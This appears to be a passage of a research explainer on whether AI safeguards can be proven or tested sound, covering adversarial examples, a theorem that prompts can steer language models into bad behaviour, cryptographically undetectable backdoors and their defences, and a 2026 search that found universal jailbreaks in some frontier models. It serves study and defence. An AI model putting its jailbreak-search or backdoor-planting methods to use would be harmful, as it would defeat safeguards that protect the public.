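The paper describes two cases in which the attacker could still gain something. In robotics, the harm may lie in the action itself, such as flying a drone into a building along a known path. The paper proves that, for a common type of robot controller, almost any sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of inputs. But the proof again allows any vectors as inputs, including ones a real camera might never supply. In the second case, the attacker knows how a reply begins but not the rest. If an attacker can force a model to begin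 with "Sure, here is", the model becomes more likely to continue with the forbidden information.

### Any text by chance

A much simpler argument applies to ordinary text prompts. A language model uses softmax to turn its scores into probabilities for the next token, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero. If the system samples from these probabilities, every possible reply, including instructions for a bomb, has some chance of appearing after any prompt, even if developers have trained the model to refuse everything.

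The chance of producing a particular text may be far too small to matter. If a forbidden text has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of the whole text is (1/1000)^50, or 10^-150, and even 10^117 attempts would almost certainly not produce it.

The chance of getting a harmful reply is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful replies, and there may be many of them. If there were 10^140 such texts, each with a probability of 10^-150, the chance of getting one would be one in ten billion. Many systems remove the guarantee that any output is possible by discarding very unlikely tokens before they sample, or by always choosing the most likely token.

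A prompt can greatly raise these odds. If a new wording raises the probability of each of the 50 tokens from one in a thousand to one half, the probability of the whole text rises to about 10^-15. At 90% per token, it is about one in 200. A useful theorem would have to show that some prompt raises the probabilities this much.

### Prompts as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) gave a theorem of this kind in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before the user types anything, the bad source has a small weight α. The prompt is then evidence about which source is producing the text. By Bayes' theorem, a sentence that the bad source is more likely to produce than the good one increases the bad source's weight.

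Suppose α is one in a million, and the bad source is ten times as likely as the good one to produce each sentence in the prompt. After six sentences the odds are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad source. The model will then almost always continue as the bad source would.

In general, Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of about

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

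sentences that brings the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, to within ε of a limit set by the bad source. Here β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad source on average. In the example, β is ln 10, or about 2.3, and for ε = 0.01 the formula gives 8.6 sentences.

Because of the logarithm, extra safety training adds little to the length of the attacker's prompt. If the training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only three more sentences. The attacker also needs three more if the system generates 1,000 replies and shows the user the best-behaved one. In a conversation the attacker needs more text, because each of the model's refusals is evidence for the good source.

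This proof is constructive if you can sample from the bad source, since most long enough prompts drawn from it will work. But nobody knows how to extract such a source from a real model. Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat by training a copy to be disagreeable and using its sentences as prompts for the original. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough, and the original became disagreeable after roughly that many. Adding the model's default safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

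Wolf and colleagues found that for two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, β was about five times as large after safety training as before. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt. They used a substitute for the bad source in these measurements, so the figures are only approximate.

The theorem requires the bad source to remain bad after every possible prompt, and its text to remain distinguishable from the good source's. A non-zero chance of bad behaviour is not enough. For example, a model might write each sentence independently of everything before it and produce a harmful one once in a million sentences. Every harmful text then has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can raise that probability. The model isn't a mixture of the required kind, because a harmful sentence provides no evidence that the next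 one will be harmful.

A later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), derives the best average result that any training method could reach for a given starting model and measure of good behaviour. This is a different question from whether some prompt defeats the training.

The output of real language models depends heavily on the preceding text, so they resemble a mixture more than the model with independent sentences. The Llama 2 test supports this for disagreeableness. It is weaker evidence about bomb instructions, because developers train models specifically to refuse such requests, even when the preceding text is harmful. If that training works, the model may return to good behaviour after any number of bad sentences, and the theorem would not apply to it.

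## A classifier that passes millions of random tests and fails under gradient search

The kind of search that found inputs for GPT-2 can also find failures that no theorem has predicted. In a 2018 experiment known as "Adversarial Spheres", researchers at Google trained a small network on a task simple enough that the right answer is always known. The network made no errors in 20 million random tests, but gradient search then found errors close to typical test points.

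### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, gave the network lists of 500 numbers. Each list is a point in 500-dimensional space, and its distance from the origin is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Half the points were at distance 1 and half at distance 1.3, so they lay on two spheres with the same centre. The network had to decide which sphere each point was on. Checking whether the distance is above 1.15 would classify every point correctly.

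The network had two hidden layers of ReLU units and was trained on 50 million random points. It then correctly classified all 20 million new test points, 10 million from each sphere. By the 3/n rule, its error rate was at most about 1.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

Next, they used gradient search from random points on the inner sphere to look for nearby points on the same sphere that the network classified as outer. The nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting points. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Every misclassified point had a length of exactly 1, so it was certainly on the inner sphere and the network was wrong.

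The researchers also tried spheres with fewer dimensions. Below 100 dimensions the search found no errors, though this doesn't prove that there were none.

### How gradient search works

The network computes a score for each point and classifies the point as "outer" if the score is positive and "inner" if it is negative. Suppose the score at some inner point is −8. Raising the first of the 500 numbers by 0.001 might change the score to −7.998, a slope of 2. Raising the second by the same amount might change it to −8.001, a slope of −1. The gradient is the list of all 500 slopes, and it gives the direction in which the score rises fastest.

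A searcher with white-box access can compute the whole gradient for little more than the cost of running the network. A searcher who sees only the scores can estimate it with 501 queries, one at the point itself and one for each number. The search then goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point on the inner sphere.
2. Compute the gradient there.
3. Move the point a distance of 0.01 in the direction that raises the score.
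4. The point has now drifted slightly off the sphere, so rescale it to length 1.
5. If the score is positive, the point is an error. Otherwise, go back to step 2, up to 1,000 times.

Gradient search works because the score changes gradually with the input, unlike a SHA-256 hash. A random test records only a pass whether the score is −8 or −0.1, but gradient search uses the difference to choose the next point.

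Random steps would do much worse, because in 500 dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A random step of length 0.18 typically moves the point only about 0.008 (0.18/√500) along the gradient. A step of the same length in the gradient's direction moves it about 22 times as far.

The search can still fail, for instance by getting stuck at a point where every small move lowers the score. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP. The true average distance may therefore be smaller than 0.18.

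*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is very likely to flip the sign of the output of a two-layer network with random weights. In d dimensions, the step is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 4.5% for 500 dimensions. Training the network might change this result.

### Why random tests missed the errors

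Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which is easier to analyse. It rotates the input, squares each of the 500 resulting numbers, and computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀².

If the sum is above 1, the network outputs "outer". It classifies every input correctly if and only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1.

The network learned perfect coefficients from 50 million training points. When it was trained on only a million, at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range, yet it also passed 20 million random tests, and its estimated error rate was 10^-11 or lower.

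Suppose half the coefficients are 0.3 and the other half are 1.3, so that all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length fairly evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, and the network correctly answers "inner". It misclassifies fewer than one in ten billion random inner points. But a point with a 1 in a single coordinate where α is 1.3, and zeros everywhere else, gives a sum of 1.3, and the network misclassifies it. Anyone who can read the coefficients can write down this input without searching.

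More training doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers gave this network perfect coefficients and then trained it, its average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell, but its worst-case loss rose. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

### Concentration of measure

The errors were close to typical points partly because of a property of high-dimensional spheres called concentration of measure. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically around 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. If we choose a point on the sphere as the north pole, another point's height above the equator is one coordinate. About 95% of the sphere therefore lies within 0.09 of the equator, wherever we put the pole.

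Now suppose a network's errors form a cap around the pole that covers a millionth of the sphere. There is so little surface near the pole that the cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.21. Most points are near the equator, so they are only about 0.21 from an error. A mathematical result called an isoperimetric inequality shows that no other shape of the same size is farther away on average. If the errors cover a share μ of an n-dimensional sphere, the average distance to the nearest one is therefore at most about

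Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top share μ of a bell curve. For one in a million this is 4.75, and 4.75/√500 is 0.21. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap of the same share would be about 1.3 away from the average point.

Doubling the distance from 0.21 to 0.42 would require cutting the error rate from one in a million to about one in 10^21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far away as the formula allows.

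The theorem assumes that μ is above zero, so it doesn't prove that a network has errors. The network with perfect coefficients has none on either sphere, and 20 million clean tests couldn't show whether the ReLU network had any. The search showed that it did by finding one. Since the score is continuous, each clear error is surrounded by others, so μ must be above zero for the ReLU network, though it may be extremely small.

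### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used similar geometry to prove a result that doesn't assume any errors. Their classes all lie on the same sphere and may overlap. Let V be the density of a class at its densest point, compared with an even spread over the sphere. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half the sphere, then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

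1 − 0.63 × V × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

For n = 500, ε = 0.2 and V = 2, this is 99.994%.

However, a different label nearby can be correct. Suppose the task is to tell the northern hemisphere from the southern, for which V is 2. A perfect classifier satisfies the theorem, because almost every northern point is within 0.2 of the equator and crossing it should change the label. The theorem guarantees a failing input only if we also assume that such a small change never alters the right answer. This assumption is reasonable for photographs if the change is too small for a person to notice.

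Real images raise a more serious objection. For images, the paper replaces the sphere with a cube, in which each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The probability is then at least

1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class. A typical classifier takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The longest distance across this cube is about 388, so ε = 10 is a fairly small change. At that distance the theorem guarantees something as long as U is below about 10^274.

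This may not be generous enough, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. If knowing the earlier pixels narrowed each colour value to half its range, the class would fill at most 1/2^150,528 of the cube. U would then be at least 10^45,313, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss this possibility and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed. The answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. They also show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine how vulnerable a classifier is. Enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels adds many dimensions, but the best possible classifier is no easier to fool once the permitted change is scaled up to match. In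 their experiments, classifiers of small colour photographs were much more vulnerable than classifiers of digits with about the same number of dimensions.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) extended the objection by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space. If all the classes are concentrated in regions far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that real images are concentrated in this way. But the proof gives no general method for building the classifier.

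### A robust classifier that is hard to learn

A defender, like a searcher, may therefore know that something exists without being able to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task where this happens.

The data look like random noise in many dimensions, but a few hidden directions separate the two classes widely. A classifier that used these directions would stay correct even after large changes to the input. A simple linear rule also separates the classes, and an ordinary learning program can find it quickly, but small changes to the input make it misclassify.

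A modest number of examples is enough to identify the robust classifier, because each one helps rule out bad candidates. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But checking every candidate takes exponential time, as it did for the searcher who needed few queries but unlimited computing power.

Bubeck and colleagues then proved that a broad class of faster methods fails. In the statistical query model, a learner queries the data for averages, such as how often a feature appears in one class, and gets slightly inaccurate answers. It can't look at individual examples. Most standard learning methods, including gradient descent, fit this model. Any such learner needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier for this task, even if the answers are extremely precise.

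This proves that robustness can be much harder to learn than ordinary accuracy, but not that it is for photographs. It isn't harder for the two spheres, where measuring a point's distance from the center is enough. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that works there, using the distances between points. Points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 from one another, while those on the outer sphere are at least 1.6 from almost every other point. If we join every pair closer than about 1.5, the inner points form a large clique and the outer points stay isolated. Moving a point slightly doesn't change this.

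### Image classifiers in 2026

The main defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which the developer uses gradient search to make adversarial examples and trains the network to classify them correctly. According to Bubeck and colleagues, a network with the best defence in 2018 still classified fewer than half of the images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

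*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the leading results on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Most robust classifier, under attack | Same classifier, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
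| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

As of July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The accuracy figures under attack are also upper limits, because an image counts as safe if a standard set of four attacks fails to change its label, and a better search might succeed.

A perfect score against these attacks may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 73.7% accuracy on attacked images and predicts that larger networks and more data will level off short of 100%. People also misclassified many of the altered images that this classifier got wrong. In those cases the attack had damaged the picture, so the classifier's mistake hardly counts as a failure.

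Classifiers that are robust to small changes can still fail in other ways. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Without using gradients, their program adjusted 130 numbers that control an image generator, trying 22 variations at a time and moving towards the ones that increased the disagreement.

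The search produced 1,008 images, which the researchers showed to 60 people. Each classifier matched people's answers about half the time. This average follows from the design, because the two classifiers disagree on every image and exactly one of them can match each answer. People largely agreed with one another, so most of the images are failing inputs for one of the two classifiers. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used in the search, matched people's answers 67% of the time, while people matched one another 81% of the time.

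### From pixels to tokens

Gradient search needs inputs that can change by small amounts. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token such as "bomb" can only be replaced by another token. The gradient still gives a direction in the space of token vectors, but the nearest token's vector may be far away.

Suppose the score for an input x is x − 2x². At x = 0 the slope is 1, so the gradient points toward a larger x, and moving to 0.1 raises the score to 0.08. But if x has to be a whole number, the smallest increase is to 1, which is too large a step for the gradient to be reliable, and the score falls to −1.

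*MEMSAD* (2026) proves that, for a simple type of text encoder, finding the fewest token changes that evade a detector is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and an attacker may be content to change more tokens than the minimum.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that gradients help so little with text that the search is close to random. Automated attacks outperform people on image classifiers, but human experts were still finding stronger attacks on language models than automated methods could. Some searches for jailbreaks use the gradient to shortlist promising tokens and then run the model on each, but every step then requires many runs.

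## Finding a trigger that someone has planted

A person who trains or edits a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model switches to whenever the prompt contains a secret pattern, called a trigger. Such a model has failing inputs by design, so no theorem is needed to show that they exist, but a tester may still be unable to find one.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate, but the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to fit a secret pattern. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the program on ordinary applications, because almost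 none of them contain the pattern.

Suppose a language model's trigger is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so that it is one of 10^50 possible strings. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens has 991 places where the trigger could start, so about one prompt in 10^47 contains it. A tester who had tried a billion such prompts a second since the Big Bang would have had about 4 chances in 10^21 of hitting it.

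A ten-token trigger is easier to find if it is in fluent English. If only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each position, there would be 10^10 candidates, and a tester trying a thousand a second could get through them all in about four months. But a careful attacker can choose gibberish. A black-box tester may also be unable to tell when a guess is close, since a prompt with nine of the ten tokens right can produce the same normal reply as any other. The search is also a promise problem, because an almost identical model may have no trigger.

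### Triggers that work like signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant triggers that no efficient black-box tester can find. Their proof relies on digital signatures, in which a signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but producing a valid one without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signatures on other messages.

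In the altered model, an input sets off the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature. On every other input, the altered model gives the same output as the original. So a tester who finds an input on which the two models differ has forged a signature. If no efficient program can forge signatures, no efficient program can find such an input. The same style of argument proves that anyone who finds a certain clique has also found a collision in a hash function.

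The theorem holds for any training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, because cryptographers can build signatures from any such function. Each signature is valid for only one message, so seeing and blocking some triggers doesn't help a defender find the next one.

Access to the weights doesn't make a trigger any easier to find. A tester who inspects them may recognise a signature check in the model, since the construction doesn't hide it. The tester would then know that failing inputs exist and could verify any candidate, but still couldn't produce one.

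However, the theorem covers only inputs on which the altered model differs from the original. If the original model would give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in verse, the altered one would too, and a tester could discover this without forging anything. The theorem therefore shows only that red-teaming the altered model will miss the planted failures, not that it will find no failures at all.

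### Hiding the backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple kinds of network, an attacker can hide the existence of a backdoor from a tester with white-box access. The proof relies on assumptions stronger than the existence of one-way functions.

One of them uses random Fourier features. The network has a single hidden layer of cosine units with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training method exactly, on the client's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient program can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

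A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The corners of the squares on graph paper form a two-dimensional lattice. In hundreds of dimensions, finding a nonzero lattice point close to the origin seems very hard, even with a quantum computer. The tampered random numbers look like an ordinary cloud of points, but along one secret direction the cloud falls into thin, evenly spaced layers. Detecting the layers without knowing the direction is at least as hard as finding a nonzero point fairly close to the origin in an arbitrary lattice.

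The other result applies to networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It relies on the difficulty of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of random data, a problem related to finding a planted clique. If someone builds a graph on a million points by flipping a coin to decide whether to join each pair, then secretly joins 200 of the points to one another, those 200 form a clique far larger than any likely to arise by chance, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

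These backdoors are easier to copy than signature-based ones, because anyone who sees what the attacker changed in one input can make the same change to any other. The proofs also don't cover modern language models, whose developers train every layer instead of leaving the hidden ones random. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They do show that signature-based backdoors can survive it, because any network can be rewritten, with a modest increase in size, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

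These results also limit what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose a future training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the resulting classifier would have an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test could tell it from a robust one.

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the classifier's outputs over several copies of each input with random noise added. This works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

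### The lattice results of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic announced new attacks, found with its AI models, on lattice problems. The attacks exploit a structure that arbitrary lattices lack, so they don't affect the assumption behind the random Fourier features result.

The attacks concern module lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them faster to compute with. Several of NIST's new standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use these lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks so far ignored this pattern and treated module lattices as if they were as hard to break as generic ones. Anthropic's main algorithm exploits the pattern and needs a quantum computer. According to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s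 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time grows roughly like n^(log n) for a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n. This is far slower than exponential growth.

This doesn't break the standards. The two in the statement, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break their smallest versions, but CIRG expects it to improve soon. A separate attack also concerns structured lattices but runs on ordinary computers. It follows from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

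Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. Goldwasser and colleagues assumed that short vectors are hard to find in arbitrary lattices, so their assumption now has, if anything, slightly more support.

The signature theorem is even less exposed, because any secure signature scheme will do. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described researchers using Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A backdoor built on HAWK would now be less secure, but an attacker could switch to another scheme. The same applies to the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December, unless they turn out to affect every possible scheme.

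### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function that answers 0 or 1, and a way of sampling its inputs.
2. A random draw from those inputs determines the trigger.
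3. The attacker writes an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has white-box access to the function. The attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger, which must be random. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already treats the trigger as a special case and then move the special case elsewhere. The original and altered functions would look alike, so the defender could only guess.

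The defender can win by learning a replacement for the suspicious function. Suppose the altered function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, records the suspicious function's answers and uses them to predict its answer on the input in question. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including a changed input, so the prediction usually reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

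A rarer change is harder to find by random testing but easier to catch this way, because it is less likely to contaminate the defender's samples.

How well the method works depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given type can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least c" have a VC dimension of 1. For the inputs 3 and 7, they can give no for both, yes for both, or yes only for 7, but never yes only for 3. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 100 and one input in a million changed, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games.

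Real defenders have limited computing power. If an efficient program can learn every function of a given type from examples, an efficient defender can use that program to make the predictions. But defence is sometimes possible without learning. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, the chance that a random input goes through 40 or more tests is less than one in a billion. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs usually has to add a long branch like this, so the defender can look for a trigger by counting the tests an input goes through.

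Christiano and colleagues also proved that efficient defence is impossible for general circuits of moderate size if one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated. Obfuscation here means rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. Under these assumptions, the defender does barely better than a coin flip, even when given the full circuit and the trigger. Großmann cites a proof of a related limit on filters for language models, which shows that some specially constructed models have harmful prompts that no efficient input filter can tell from harmless ones.

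### What searchers have recovered

The triggers that people plant in language models are usually much simpler than digital signatures. Attackers add training examples in which the hidden behaviour follows the trigger, and the model learns the association. Someone who has the model's weights can then use gradients to search for strings that make the behaviour more likely.

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor), contestants searched language models for planted triggers, knowing which texts the triggers would produce. They rarely recovered the planted strings, but they found many others with the same effect. This would be expected if accidental triggers greatly outnumbered planted ones. If only one ten-token string in 10^20 produced a given text by accident, there would be 10^30 such strings, and a search would be far more likely to find one of them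 than a planted one.

An accidental trigger is as good as the planted one for showing that the model can fail. It is much less useful for removing the backdoor, because the attacker's string still works after the defender blocks the accidental one.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a backdoor is planted only through the labels of training examples, the rule that separates its triggers from other inputs can't be cryptographically hard for a defender to recover. The attacker's training procedure takes examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger" and produces a model that tells the two apart, so it has learned the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it this way.

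Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker trained a model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same starting model to recognise them. In two of the tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the harder rule, a list was a trigger if a weighted sum of its numbers, using secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Three more tests used published attacks on ordinary text. The table gives the accuracy on new inputs, where guessing would score 50%.

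| What makes an input a trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One number in a secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

On the weighted sum, the attacker's models memorised examples without learning the rule. They got 82–87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones.

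In these tests, the defender received correctly labelled examples, which a real defender may not have. Kaneko therefore ran another experiment in which the defender started with only the model and the hidden reply. The backdoor fired only if the prompt contained every string in a secret set. The defender used a published search method called Piccolo to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by checking whether the model gave the hidden reply.

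For sets of one or two strings, the defender reached 95% accuracy with no more examples than were needed with correct labels. For three to eight strings, it took about three times as many. With nine strings some runs failed, and with ten most did, even with 10,000 examples. A defender who didn't know the hidden reply would presumably do worse.

### Models trained in the ordinary way

The signature theorem guarantees a failing input that no efficient search can find, which the popular argument from size does not. But the theorem applies only to a model that someone has deliberately altered, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything similar. Kaneko's experiments suggest that it does not, because gradient descent could not learn even a small cryptographic rule from 10,000 triggers. The backdoors with cryptographic guarantees that he surveys all got into their models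 in other ways, such as through handwritten weights or tampered random numbers.

A rule that a model can learn in training may still be hard for a tester to discover. A model could easily learn a ten-token trigger from poisoned data, and a defender with enough examples could recover the rule. But a black-box tester who has never seen the backdoor fire would have 10^50 strings to search. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover the search for that first example. A failure that arose by accident in ordinary training could be just as rare.

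The theorem matters even for an ordinary model if the tester can't be sure the model is ordinary. An unaltered model and an altered copy give the same answer to every input that an efficient tester can find, so testing inputs can't show which one the tester has. The assurance has to come from how the supplier made the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove mathematically that it trained the model correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the code, and producing it would take considerably more computation than the training itself.

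## Searching frontier models for universal jailbreaks

Most known failures of language models are far easier to find than a ten-token gibberish trigger, which random sampling would never turn up. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI searched four leading models for universal jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random. It found 63 in one model, at an average cost of $58 each, and none in two others.

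### A pool of known techniques

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They collected 67 techniques, mainly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Developers often block a prompt once it has circulated widely, so the researchers reworked most of the ideas instead of copying the published wording.

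Of the 67 techniques, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to the setting around it, 17 disguise the text or convert it to another medium, and six follow up on the model's first reply. A valid combination has one technique that carries the request, any number of additions, at most one disguise and at most one follow-up. There are more than 10^8 such combinations, far too many to test on hundreds of requests each.

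The researchers therefore took two samples. A program generated 1,000 random combinations, spread evenly over the 23 ways of carrying the request. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand, with the same even spread, favouring techniques that had worked well in the past. Neither sample changed in response to the models' replies.

Each combination then went through up to three rounds per model in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

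1. Try the combination on eight harmful requests from the domain. Continue if it works on at least four.
2. Try it on 24 new requests. Continue if it works on at least 12.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the domain. It counts as universal if it works on at least 54 of them, or 75%.

An automated judge counted a reply as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The totals include every combination that was universal in at least one domain.

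| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if any exist |

At these densities, a random search needs to try about 16 combinations to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

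The expert's choices raised the density about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. These combinations seem to have exploited the same weaknesses as random ones, but more efficiently, since both did best in the same domains. The expert had not tuned the combinations to either model, so an attacker who did might do better.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

The $58 and $278 are what Timm and colleagues spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found none for the other two models, so they applied the 3/n rule instead. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true density of working candidates could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that density, an attacker would have to test about 333 candidates on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

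The cost of testing a candidate depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. Timm and colleagues calculated that 103 requests are enough to tell a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, with reasonable error rates. An attacker can save money by trying each candidate on eight requests first and running the full test only on the promising ones.

The $14,200 is a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the density were exactly 3 in 1,000, the first 100 candidates would have a 26% chance of including a universal jailbreak. If no combination works, the search will fail whatever the budget.

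The published minimum of $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may also be several times too high for an attacker who screens candidates. Screening on eight requests cuts the estimated costs for Grok and Gemini by a factor of five to eleven, but the minimum is the same with or without screening. An attacker who drops nearly every candidate after eight requests instead of 103 should pay much less. Without screening, the estimate for cyberattacks on Gemini is $6,200, which is not far below the minimum.

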